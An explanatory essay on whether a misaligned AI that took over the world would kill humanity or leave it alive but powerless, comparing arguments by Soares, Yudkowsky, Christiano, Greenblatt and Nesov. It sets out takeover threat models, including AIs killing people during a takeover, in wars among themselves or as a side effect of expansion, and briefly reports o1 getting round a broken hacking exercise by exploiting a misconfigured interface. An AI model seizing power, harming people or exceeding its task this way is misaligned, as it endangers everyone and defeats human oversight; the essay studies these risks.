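# If misaligned AI would spare humanity: what changes in risk estimates, priorities and public warnings

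## Takeover, extinction and loss of power as separate outcomes

Misaligned AI systems have goals that seriously conflict with what their developers intended. An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which such systems gain effectively all power over the world without human consent. In many warnings about advanced AI, the result is the death of every human. Some researchers who take the danger just as seriously expect a takeover to leave many people alive but without power.

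If misaligned AI took over but spared humanity, eight billion people would go on living, with food, medicine and company perhaps better than today's. AI systems would run industry, government, research and the settlement of space, and no human would ever again decide anything that matters. For people alive at the time, this outcome could avoid nearly all the harm of extinction, since they and their children would survive. It could be almost as bad as extinction for the people who might have lived over the following billions of years under human direction, because AI systems would decide in either case whether those people ever exist.

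Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, thinks a future much like this one is a likely result of current AI development. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he describes a humanity that can have any quality of life possible with fairly small resources. But a given amount of matter supports only so much computation, so nobody could grow to the level of the AI systems in charge, and in the very distant future, limited resources would limit lifespans too.

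*But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a short essay by Nate Soares, considers what an indifferent AI would do. In the comments, one reader objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the distant future. Soares replied that many people profess such preferences, but guessed that on reflection they would find they had been mistaken. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky answer a similar challenge in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that the lives of people now alive and the long-term future both matter, and that not building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) serves both.

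### What the terms cover

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power of civilisations that come from Earth. The AIs must go egregiously against their developer's intentions, and no other group of humans can be controlling them, so a coup by people who use obedient AI does not count. Power that humans hand over in a trade does not count either, if the AIs largely keep their side of the deal. He also excludes futures in which emulated human minds (people running as software) hold an appreciable share of the power.

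Extinction means that every human is dead, so writers have to decide what counts as death. Greenblatt counts an alteration of a person's mind as death if it happens without her informed consent and she would consider it about as bad as dying, or if it turns her into an extremely different person. By this definition, an AI that rewired everyone to approve of it would have killed everyone. Uploading, which means scanning a brain to run it on a computer, counts as death only if the person would object to it on reflection. For extinction, he also requires that the takeover cause the deaths and that they be complete within 300 years. People who make an informed choice to cease existing do not count towards extinction.

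These choices can change whether a scenario counts as extinction. An AI might, for example, scan every brain on Earth, let the bodies die and run the scans in comfort. If the people consented, nobody has died under Redwood Research's definition, but humanity is extinct under a definition that requires living human bodies. Soares makes the related point that an AI which builds some optimised facsimile of humanity has still killed the originals. Two people can therefore agree about what will happen but report different probabilities of extinction.

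Mass death is the outcome in which a takeover kills a large share of people but leaves survivors. No standard threshold exists. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to Soares at length, speaks of billions of deaths, and another reply in the same thread uses a threshold of more than 99% of people. Those thresholds differ by most of the present population. Expected fatalities need no threshold. They are the share of living people who die, averaged over possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

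Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but never again have more say over the future than AI systems leave them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes disempowered humans as unable to command resources meaningfully or influence outcomes, and distinguishes two degrees of economic disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth, and may even grow richer, while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks prosperous, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The eight billion survivors in the opening case are relatively disempowered.

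Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with how people could lose power without a takeover. Firms, states and cultural institutions, each under competitive pressure, replace people with AI one step at a time, until people can no longer steer anything important by voting or spending. Disempowerment therefore doesn't require a takeover, although a takeover by definition causes it. They also argue that people who lose enough power might become unable even to keep themselves alive.

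Other writers use these terms more loosely. Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, treats extinction as one example of permanent disempowerment. The word "doom" is even looser. It appears in "P(doom)", an informal name for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, and Nesov complains in *Levels of Doom* that it is used for both extinction and disempowerment. He adds that many people already feel disempowered and are fine, so they take "disempowerment" to mean something close to a good future, while others take it to mean extinction. Here, "disempowerment" refers only to outcomes in which people are alive.

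An existential catastrophe, as the philosopher Toby Ord defines it, is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is one kind. Survival without power may be another, but that needs an argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) sets out six premises that lead from the feasibility of powerful AI agents to catastrophe. His fifth is that some AI systems' pursuit of power will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and his sixth is that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a more recent discussion of the same argument, also keeps these two premises separate. Neither premise mentions extinction, so a reader can accept Carlsmith's whole argument and still expect every living person to survive.

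The potential at stake is usually the cosmic endowment, the matter and energy in reachable space that a civilisation from Earth could one day use. Nesov cites an estimate of about four billion reachable galaxies. *How big is the cosmic endowment* reproduces a passage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) that estimates how many human lives such resources could support. Bostrom starts from the number of stars that probes could reach, estimates the computing power that structures built around those stars could supply, and divides by the amount needed to run a human-like mind. He arrives at at least 10<sup>58</sup> human lives, provided that no alien civilisation has a claim to the same stars. Readers of the extract doubted that anyone can assign value to such a future, whose inhabitants may be nothing like individual humans, and some expected expanding alien civilisations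 to cut the total sharply. One planet is a tiny part of the whole on almost any estimate, so the exact figure hardly matters when comparing takeover outcomes.

### A tree with three different totals

With these terms the possible outcomes form a short tree:

```
Advanced AI arrives
├── no takeover
└── takeover
    ├── extinction
    └── some humans survive
        ├── mass death, survivors without power
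        └── most people live, without power
```

The probability of reaching the extinction branch is a product:

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover)

This covers only extinction through a takeover. A pandemic that someone engineers with AI's help, or a gradual displacement of the kind Kulveit and colleagues describe, would need separate branches.

Two people who agree on the chance of takeover can still differ several-fold on the chance of extinction. If *e* is the probability of extinction given takeover, and *d* is the average share of people who die in a takeover that leaves survivors, then the expected share of people killed by takeover is P(takeover) × [*e* + (1 − *e*) × *d*].

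The expected loss of long-term value has the same form. It is P(takeover) × [*e* + (1 − *e*) × *s*], where *s* is the share of the future's value lost when humans survive without power, and extinction is assumed for the moment to destroy all of it. If survivors keep one millionth of the resources humanity could have had, and value is proportional to resources, *s* is 0.999999. The expected loss is then almost equal to P(takeover), whatever the value of *e*.

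The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In both columns, the chance of takeover is 20%, *d* is 30%, and survivors are left with a millionth of the endowment. The columns differ only in how likely extinction is after a takeover.

| | Extinction given takeover: 80% | Extinction given takeover: 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction | 16% | 4% |
| Expected fatalities from takeover, as a share of living people | 17% | 9% |
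| Expected loss of long-term value | 20% | 20% |

From the left column to the right, the probability of extinction falls by three quarters and expected fatalities fall by about half, but the long-term loss shows no visible change. Halving the chance of takeover would halve every figure in the table.

The bottom row depends on assumptions about value that not everyone accepts. Carlsmith points out that someone optimistic about the future misaligned systems would build should think disempowerment much less bad. On that view, the loss after extinction might also be less than total. Someone who thinks an outcome is bad only if it is bad for particular people, so that lives never begun are no loss, would set the bottom row aside and look at the deaths and how the survivors live.

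### Reasons offered for survival and for death

Writers who expect many people to survive an AI takeover start from how little the AI would give up by sparing them. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads might use closer to a trillionth. A very slight motive could therefore be enough, and the notes describe two possible ones. First, the AI might itself care a little about people. Nesov suggests that this could result from training on human writing, or from a partly successful attempt to give the AI human values. Second, others might reward the AI for keeping humans alive. Aliens it later meets could do this, and so, more speculatively, could distant agents through acausal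 trade, in which parties who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return.

The expected causes of death would arise at different times. During the takeover itself, killing large numbers of people might raise the odds of success, and failed attempts could also kill many. Afterwards humans might remain a threat because, as Soares observes, a species that has just built one superintelligence could build a rival to it. AI systems that expand their industry as fast as possible might also boil the oceans, take the biosphere apart for energy or enclose the sun, killing people as a side effect. Christiano thinks conflict among AI systems is the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover, since a lead of a few days would matter little to AI civilisation as a whole but could decide a war between two of its members. Greenblatt adds a less likely cause,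 which is that an AI may have acquired during training a specific desire about humans that it can satisfy only by killing or remaking them.

### Who disagrees, and what depends on it

Soares and Greenblatt both expect that an AI with full power and no motive to keep humans alive would end up killing them. They disagree about whether a small motive is likely and whether it would be enough. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem (the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend). Yudkowsky argues that even if sparing humanity took only a tiny share of an AI's resources, that would be little reason to expect the AI to do it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he compares the sunlight that falls on Earth to $77 out of a billionaire's $170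 billion, which the billionaire still does not hand over on request. Greenblatt and Christiano think confidence that everyone would die is unwarranted, though both consider deaths on an enormous scale a serious possibility. Nesov is more optimistic about survival, and his baseline is that humanity loses power without going extinct.

Four practical questions hang on this dispute:

- What happens to estimates of AI risk, and to the surveys that collect them, once takeover and extinction have separate probabilities?
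- How much priority does preventing a takeover deserve if many people would live through it?
- What should researchers and campaigners tell a public that may hear "doom" as a forecast of its own death?
- Can anyone do useful work now on how AI systems would treat people after a takeover, and would that work draw effort away from preventing one?

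## The view that takeover would kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a mistake to expect a misaligned AI to spare humanity, and that this expectation should therefore not change how people judge the risk or respond to it. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads as president. They argue that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them in the course of doing other things, and that an AI built with anything like present methods would be indifferent, or so close to it that the difference would not help.

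Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* defends only the first part of the argument, but several readers took it for the whole. He replied in the comments that to conclude everyone will probably die, one also needs the claim that AI is unlikely to care about people at all.

### What an indifferent AI would do with the Earth and the sun

Soares starts with the energy stored in living things. He recalls, from a calculation he had not checked in years, that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to the same area in a day. That is very little compared with the sun's output, but an AI with no interest in living things could use both. It would burn the biosphere as long as doing so yielded more energy than it used. The extra energy would let it think, design and launch probes slightly sooner, and so get to more galaxies before the expansion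 of the universe carries them out of reach.

An AI that left the biosphere alone could still kill it by using the sun. If the AI surrounded the sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) or took it apart for fuel, Earth would freeze. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), adds that the danger would begin earlier, because the AI will start out on Earth, where it could boil off the oceans to cool its computers.

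Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that we shouldn't expect an AI to spare Earth just because it would give up very little by doing so. The essay answers a common objection, which he had met among "effective accelerationists" (people who want AI development to go faster), that Earth is a tiny part of a large solar system. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light, so an AI that left a gap for it would lose that share of the sunlight. Yudkowsky compares the AI to a billionaire who won't give someone $77, a similarly small share of his fortune. The billionaire may give away plenty of money, but even if he spent his whole fortune on things chosen at random, at $77 each, he would pay for fewer than three billion of them. There are far more possible things than that, so he would be unlikely to pay for any particular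 one.

The supplement makes the same argument about a smaller amount of power. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. An AI would supply it only if it valued the result more than anything else it could do with that power. Leaving a gap in the collectors would also take some engineering. Collectors nearer the sun than Earth have to orbit faster, so a fixed gap would move ahead of the planet, and the collectors' infrared radiation would overheat Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

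Christiano, whose estimates of what it would take to spare humanity are close to Greenblatt's, draws the opposite conclusion, that even a tiny preference about people, for or against, would decide whether the AI spares them. The arguments from the biosphere and the sun therefore work only if the AI is completely indifferent to people. Yudkowsky more or less agrees. He says his essay refutes only the claim that the size of the solar system would protect humanity from an unaligned AI, and that any argument for survival has to include a step at which the AI cares about people.

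He also argues that an AI would want all of the sun's energy, instead of stopping at a few gigawatts, because training a system to solve harder problems makes it more tenacious. The chess program Stockfish has nothing like human passion, but it fights for every pawn because that is part of being good at winning. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 showed similar persistence in a hacking exercise when the target program failed to start. It scanned the network, found a badly configured control interface, and launched a new copy of the target with an instruction to print the secret text that o1 was supposed to steal.

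That example shows a system persisting at a task its makers had set, which is less ambitious than wanting a star. Yudkowsky's commercial argument seems stronger to me because it does not require every AI to be ambitious. If a company's AI went off to the woods with one solar panel, the company would count that as a failure and build another. But tenacity doesn't settle whether an AI cares about people, and even a very ambitious AI could leave the gap if it had some reason to.

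### Trade and the threat of a rival

People might try to trade with the AI for sunlight. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, a country that is worse at producing everything can still trade with a more productive one in a way that benefits both. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

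The theorem assumes that both countries continue to exist. It doesn't show that Sylvania's labour is worth more to Freedonia than Sylvania's land. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could use a patch of sunlight to produce more of what an AI values than the AI could produce from it directly. Horses were useful until cars arrived, and then their numbers fell sharply. Soares says that cows survive largely because humans cannot yet rearrange a cow's parts into something more useful. An AI that could rearrange matter at will would take people apart and build a better trading partner.

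This is persuasive about human labour, but people could be useful to an AI in other ways. One commenter on Soares's post pointed to their value for science and to the AI's uncertainty about how other powerful beings would react if it killed them. Christiano suggests that a surviving civilisation could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that treat their humans kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a selfish reason to be kind. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* defends this family of ideas against Soares and traces it to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

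If any of these incentives works, an AI could spare people without caring about them. The argument that takeover would kill everyone therefore requires that the AI have no sufficient reason of any kind to keep people alive. Soares finds the exotic reasons implausible, though he grants that an AI might well save people's brain states and sell them to aliens.

Soares's last argument is that people might build a rival superintelligence. The AI could try to prevent this by watching everyone forever, but clever opponents would try to get around the surveillance, and Soares thinks taking people apart would be much easier.

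Soares argues that an AI could like humans a little and still kill them because they were dangerous. The argument requires that guarding them take a lot of resources. Christiano thinks it would take very little, and that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. Another commenter imagined several superintelligent police for every person, who could also run the human habitat, and judged that they would need modest resources compared with keeping the person alive. These replies assume an AI already in secure control. Christiano accepts that a weaker AI, still taking over, might be unable to make itself safe without killing people. So Soares's argument looks strongest during the takeover and weakens as the AI's power grows.

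Some readers also objected to the phrase "the AI" because it implies a single system in charge. Others replied that several AIs could divide everything among themselves and leave humanity out, much as the colonial powers conquered other peoples while fighting one another. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive lead fairly easily, so he puts less weight than Christiano does on long wars between AIs as a cause of human deaths.

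### Why even slight care would be hard to instil

The view that takeover would kill everyone now depends mostly on Soares's claim that even slight care for humans is almost as hard to instil in an AI as full alignment. He means care that would hold up "under reflection", when the AI thinks over its own goals.

In the post he does not argue for this in full but refers readers to two older ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so an AI would not come to value people merely by getting smarter. The fragility of value is the idea that a future can lose nearly all its worth if the values behind it lack one important part. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page in the book's supplement, describes a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so would give everyone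 the same "best" day over and over.

In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares compared AI training to evolution. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes. Our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat healthily, but with better technology the same taste led to junk food, and people who enjoyed sex invented birth control. An observer of early humans could not have told whether they cared about reproduction itself or about things that happened to go with it, because both theories predicted the same behaviour. Soares thinks the helpfulness of today's chatbots is equally poor evidence of what they care about. He looks instead at their failures, such as encouraging users who are experiencing psychosis, even though the same chatbots, when asked, say that such a person should be told to get some sleep.

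I think this evidence supports a weaker conclusion than he needs. If helpful behaviour fits both theories, it can't count against a small amount of genuine care. A chatbot that flatters a deluded user shows that its makers did not get the drives they wanted, but some of the drives it does have may still concern the user's welfare. The evidence bears on whether an AI would care about people enough to be trusted with the world, whereas Christiano asks whether it would care at a level of one part in a billion. He knows of no plausible model of AI psychology that would justify confidence that it would not.

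One of the two central points in the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 5* is that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so an AI would be unlikely to keep people around for the sake of some other goal. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* illustrates this with an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, but the AI could arrange the same atoms more symmetrically. Even if it insisted on human bodies, it could clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using few resources. Farmers who wanted eggs and meat similarly bred some chickens with breasts so large that the birds cannot walk, and the pressure to treat chickens better comes from people who care about chickens. The symmetry example counts against plans that rely on an AI's love of truth or beauty, but it doesn't address the possibility that an AI cares a little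 about people themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs will pick up preferences from every concept in their training data, which they consider a human quirk that may come from peer pressure and tribal life. Even if an AI did acquire a weak preference for "free people getting what they want", and spent a millionth or a billionth of the universe on it, they argue that its other preferences would interfere and it would probably want to alter the humans it preserved. Soares points out that humans cared about wolves a little and bred them into dogs. Similarly, humans who care about nature might, with enough power, remove the parasites that eat animals alive.

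The phrase also has many readings. The AI might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the moral views of the 2020s, or value all animals nearly as much as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Soares similarly argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that human kindness is full of detail and that a very different mind would fill in the details differently.

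Nesov disagrees, arguing in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that if a superintelligence decides to preserve a future for humanity at all, it has no reason to do so badly within whatever resources it allots. A commenter on Soares's post suggests a motive that would give an AI less reason to alter the humans it spared. An AI shaped by human culture might respect the boundaries of beings that already exist, without wanting to create or improve humans.

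I doubt that anyone can settle by reasoning alone whether takeover would kill everyone. But several of the supplement's bad endings, such as the world stuck with the morals of the 2020s, leave humans alive. If those endings are likely, they are a reason to expect humanity to survive on terrible terms rather than everyone dying.

### What they count as death

Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". He still expects humanity to die, because he thinks the AI would satisfy that preference with an optimised imitation of humans, much as people preserving nature might alter it to suit their own taste.

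He treats stored minds the same way. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, also from the supplement, describes the most plausible way its authors know for humanity to go on living. In this scenario, the AI keeps records of the people it killed, and its probes eventually meet aliens, some of whom buy a copy and run the recorded people as software for their own purposes. Those people could then debate, in their zoo, whether it was technically true that "everyone died". The page's authors mostly expect superintelligence to just kill us, "but only mostly", and they say the exotic exceptions are mostly unhappy.

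Soares considers you and your family dead if a fire consumes your bodies, whatever happens to the recordings of you. He points out that most people say they believe in an afterlife but still warn their friends about lethal dangers without mentioning it. Under Redwood Research's definition, by contrast, someone who would be glad to wake up as software might not have died. Another commenter on the post estimated the chance of killings but didn't count cases where the AI preserves everyone's brains and later revives them.

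The dispute is partly about probability, not just definitions. Flesh-and-blood humans confined to the solar system, with their technology permanently held at a low level, would be alive by anybody's definition. Soares agrees that he shouldn't describe that outcome as humanity dying, but he thinks it is improbable.

### How sure Soares is

Soares does not rule out with high confidence that humanity might get a small future, such as an asteroid converted into a computer, a place in an alien zoo, or even a star. He says he has given the question little thought because the answer matters little to him compared with securing the cosmic endowment for a wonderful future. From that limited thought, he sees no plausible way for humanity to continue without going through something he would call death.

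In the podcast interview he says much more bluntly that building superhuman AI soon with anything like modern methods would be "a death sentence". The two statements are compatible if the asteroid and the zoo come after everyone's death. But his doubt that people would live on in their own bodies, without power, rests on a judgement he says he has not examined closely.

He can stop there because he values the far future so highly. According to the supplement, humanity's loss of all but a millionth or a billionth of the universe would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, even if the AI kept some happy humans in a "terrarium". For readers who care mainly about people alive today, that loss matters less, and a great deal depends on whether an AI would really have no reason to keep anyone alive.

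## The view that many would survive and the priority stays the same

Christiano, Greenblatt and Nesov all think an AI could easily have some reason to keep people alive, and all three still want humanity to avoid a takeover. In a 2023 reply to Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put the chance that a takeover kills billions of people closer to 50% than 99%. He also thought Soares had done a bad job of explaining why the chance was 50% rather than 1%, and asked him to start with how much more an AI would gain by killing people.

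### How little an AI would gain

Christiano guesses that sparing humanity would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources, which is close to Greenblatt's guess. Most of that would be lost by expanding industry slowly enough at first to keep Earth habitable, which he thinks would mean a delay closer to a month than a year. (He finds death from the by-products of rapid industry much more plausible than death from a Dyson sphere.) Galaxies pass out of reach over billions of years, so a month's delay would lose very little. If reachable resources shrank evenly to nothing over ten billion years, for example, it would lose one part in 120 billion. The energy in the biosphere, which Soares stressed, is negligible even compared with that.

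A faster expansion would make the sacrifice even smaller. Christiano thinks that on MIRI's picture of AI progress, which he finds implausible, the delay would be hours or days. So the view of the people most confident that everyone would die also implies that an AI would give up very little by sparing humanity.

This is why Christiano thinks a tiny preference would be enough. He estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is $100 a year, and thinks most human societies would pay far more than that for things like decent treatment of fictional characters and respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

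### Whether an AI would care even that much

He made the case more fully in comments on a later post by Soares. There he defines "kindness" as the share of its resources an agent would spend helping existing weak agents get what they want. People kill cows for a worthwhile gain, but not for an arbitrarily small one, and he thinks humanity as a whole would give much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting weaker creatures' preferences. He reads Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90% sure that an AI would give less than a trillionth, which would make it a million times less kind than the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed. He also argues that selection would hardly act against so slight a preference, and that a mind with many unrelated preferences has many chances to include it.

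One objection is that humans single out kindness after the fact, only because they happen to be kind. Christiano accepts this objection for a trait such as love of art. But any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI is going to kill it, so the question isn't peculiar to humans.

Yudkowsky explains human kindness as the result of accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their use of empathy to predict one another. Christiano replies that if ten separate accidents each made humans kinder, other minds will have had their own accidents. AI training offers some obvious ones, since it rewards systems for treating people well and has them imitate human writing. He found one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives mostly while our ancestors were not very intelligent, whereas training keeps shaping an AI as it gets smarter and could eventually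 remove its kindness. He thinks this would happen only if kindness made the AI do worse in training.

One kind species is weak evidence about AI, but it makes near-certainty that AI would be unkind look odd. Christiano doesn't claim much more. He says the arguments against kindness could bring his probability that AI would be kind down to about 50%, perhaps somewhat lower, but nowhere near zero.

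Soares granted that if an AI used a trillionth of its resources to satisfy people's preferences in precisely the right way, people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubted that humans themselves are kind in this sense. He might spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but he would rather spend it helping them grow into creatures that understand friendship. An AI might improve people in the same spirit, and they might hate the result. Christiano answered that ordinary people would try something else if they saw that their help horrified the creatures receiving it, and that this takes no great philosophical precision. By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved somewhat towards expecting a random misaligned AI to keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them. This concession was small, since the only threshold he mentioned was one in a thousand,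 and it did not extend to whether people would like what happened to them.

A better objection came from a reader of the Redwood Research notes, who argued that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents would buy only peaches, rather than one apple in every hundred purchases. With about four billion galaxies in reach, a billionth of the total is four galaxies, and an AI might have better uses for them than one inhabited planet. Greenblatt agreed that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged would not keep humans. He was predicting a different motive, one that makes an agent willing to give up a little to avoid harming those who already exist. Even fairly utilitarian people, he said, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Whether AI systems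 will have such a motive is an open question, and knowing that human survival would take few resources doesn't help answer it.

### How billions could still die

Christiano names three causes of death that he considers likelier than complete indifference:

- War between AI systems, which he ranks first. Besides rushing to get ahead of a rival, an AI might seize resources that people depend on.
- Weakness. An AI without secure control might kill people to stop them interfering, or threaten mass killing to make humans back down and then carry the threat out.
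- Preferences that conflict with human survival. An AI might want to turn Earth in particular into a data centre, be too impatient to accept any delay, or simply dislike people.

According to the Redwood Research notes, very small motives to spare humans probably wouldn't much reduce deaths from the takeover itself or from an active wish to harm people. An AI would avoid those deaths only if keeping humans alive were one of its main aims. Greenblatt also allows that an AI might care slightly about humans but never act on it, as human organisations rarely do a good job of very minor goals that need very few resources and are unrelated to their other work.

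It is harder to say how violent a takeover would be. Greenblatt points out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless because bloodshed doesn't help the plotters, and thinks some of this carries over to AI. Readers objected that coup leaders want a population to rule and trading partners who won't impose sanctions, while an AI needs neither. Greenblatt's stronger reply is that in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI development might go, the AI kills people only at the end, when doing so hardly affects its chances of success. Mass killing at any earlier stage would have provoked a response and endangered the power the AI was steadily building. An AI in a hurry, or one among several rogue systems, might not be able to wait.

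### Two reasons for the same priority

Christiano said he had not thought much about how many people would die, because he considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptably high whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. The exact figure is therefore not a big factor in how much he cares about AI risk. His other reason was that he cares a lot about humanity building an excellent civilisation, and not only about whether people die.

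A person can accept the argument from deaths without caring about the distant future, and can accept the argument from the civilisation that humanity would never build even if certain that nobody would die. But only the argument from deaths weakens as the expected death toll falls.

Another commenter objected to Christiano that a 95% chance of death ought to be almost twice as alarming as a 50% chance. Christiano replied that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of dying seemed to him about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance. Counting only the risk of death, the ratio would be 56%, so his figure is roughly consistent with also giving some weight to the loss of control. He added that even a factor of two is small compared with people's disagreement about whether a takeover could happen at all.

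### The small utopia

The same commenter worried that readers would picture the other half of cases far too cheerfully. If an AI devotes a trillionth of its resources to what people want, the survivors seem to get a small utopia, with longer and happier lives than they would have had without AI. "A 50% chance of death" then sounds like a gamble between death and paradise, which some readers might prefer to a long halt in AI development during which they would die of old age. But the commenter thought an AI with a trillionth of kindness might equally have a trillionth of some uglier human-like preference, such as enjoying its enemies' suffering or wielding arbitrary power over others, and that from a selfish point of view it might even be preferable to be killed.

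Christiano had said from the start that an AI could well care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want. He disputed only the claim that it would care so little that it would use them for their atoms. Another participant added that a trillionth of kindness doesn't imply a small utopia, because the AI may have other, much stronger preferences about humans, and that an AI might spare people without being kind, as part of a bargain with somebody else. Christiano agreed, and said his 50% estimate already allowed for spite, for wars and for AIs that care a little but fail to coordinate.

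This answers the inference that an AI's kindness would lead to utopia, but it gives little indication of how survivors would live. Christiano's 50% estimate covers only whether people die, and readers who care mainly about their own prospects also need to know what survival would be like. He thought spite unlikely, because an AI gains nothing from it in training. The commenter replied that spite might develop if developers train many AIs against one another or try to teach them a sense of justice.

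### Disempowerment in place of extinction

Nesov uses Yudkowsky's own reasoning to argue for keeping the priority. In *Levels of Doom*, he observes that Yudkowsky focuses his case on extinction because that is what Yudkowsky predicts. Nesov thinks that even if some AIs cared just enough about humanity to preserve it in some form, many of the same arguments would still show that disempowerment or worse is nearly inevitable. Objections that count against extinction but not against disempowerment therefore tend to miss the point.

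Yudkowsky's and Soares's main arguments mostly pass this test. They argue that greater intelligence doesn't bring human values, that training produces drives the developers didn't intend, and that companies will keep building more ambitious systems because less ambitious ones are less useful. If those claims are true, AI systems with their own aims end up in charge, whether or not anyone survives. The argument about sunlight does less well, because an AI that let sunlight reach Earth would disprove it, though that AI would still have taken the rest of the sun's energy. One LessWrong commenter, who expected disempowerment with 90% probability and extinction with 30% if human-level AI came within a few years, thought the case for shutting down development survives the same substitution.

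Nesov thinks the priority stays the same only if disempowerment is a problem of similar size to extinction. He thinks it is, partly because he wants people already alive to be able to grow far beyond present human abilities if they choose, with no fixed limit on how much they might eventually matter. If AIs allowed only some people to grow, and only into ornamental roles, the future would fall short of that even if everyone lived comfortably. He also knows that many people wouldn't mind, so he wants the movement against AI killing everyone to stay about extinction. If campaigners retreated to "existential risk" whenever they were challenged, they would be defending a claim that includes an outcome many people find acceptable.

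### Which readers can ignore the question

The plainest statement that the disagreement hardly matters in practice is in the Redwood Research notes, where Greenblatt writes that people probably shouldn't change their actions much if they come to expect a takeover to kill 25% of humanity instead of 90%, or if they put the chance of extinction after one at 10% instead of 90%. His own estimates lie inside both ranges. One respondent who expected about 89% of people to die in a takeover agreed that the difference wouldn't affect what to do on most worldviews. A reader commenting on the notes asked whether believing Greenblatt's numbers would change the best strategy, and concluded that even these very optimistic assumptions left an unacceptable risk. But most people who spend time on this forum already think AI risk matters, so their agreement is weak evidence of what anyone else would conclude.

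Greenblatt is plainly right that the priority stays the same if one cares mainly about the long-term future and expects AI systems to make poor use of it. If one counts only people now alive, the answer depends on how likely takeover is. At a 10% chance of takeover, his two death rates give expected deaths of 200 million and 720 million, and either figure would justify an enormous effort to prevent it. At a chance of one in ten thousand, they give 200,000 and 720,000. Preventing takeover then has to compete for money with ordinary ways of saving lives, and the 3.6-fold difference between the two estimates could decide which gets funded.

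The difference also matters when deciding whether to pause AI development for a long time. A long pause might delay treatments that would save many people now living, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of them a takeover would kill. Nesov thinks most arguments about the speed of AI development use the wrong timescale. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* he suggests that humanity could wait even 1,000 years and still get far more of the cosmic endowment than the small share AI systems might grant it within ten. Some people object that another catastrophe could destroy humanity during the wait. He replies that almost all such dangers would be man-made, and that a civilisation able to maintain a pause could probably control those too.

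He thinks the remaining arguments for speed mostly put the health and lifespan of people now alive above humanity's whole future. He doubts that many people hold this priority, since so few sign up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later technology can revive them. One reader had decided against it for other reasons, doubting that a restored brain would continue the same person's experience and that anyone would keep the storage running through a period of upheaval. Someone with those doubts could turn down cryonics and still badly want the medicine that AI might bring.

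## The view that survival makes misalignment less urgent

The most developed case for worrying less about misalignment rests on the hope that AI could cure ageing. If it could, and even a misaligned AI would probably leave people alive, people alive today might lose more by delaying AI than by going ahead with it. Some writers reach a similar conclusion because they think a future run by AI systems could be valuable in itself. Some sceptics reach it because they think killing every human is extremely hard, so most of what people call extinction risk is a risk of something less severe. These arguments depend on different assumptions, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

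### What people now alive might gain

Most people already have very little say over the future. One LessWrong reader couldn't see how disempowerment without extinction would differ much from the present for anyone except world leaders. Someone who has never influenced a government or a large company would lose little such influence, and might gain wealth and a much longer life.

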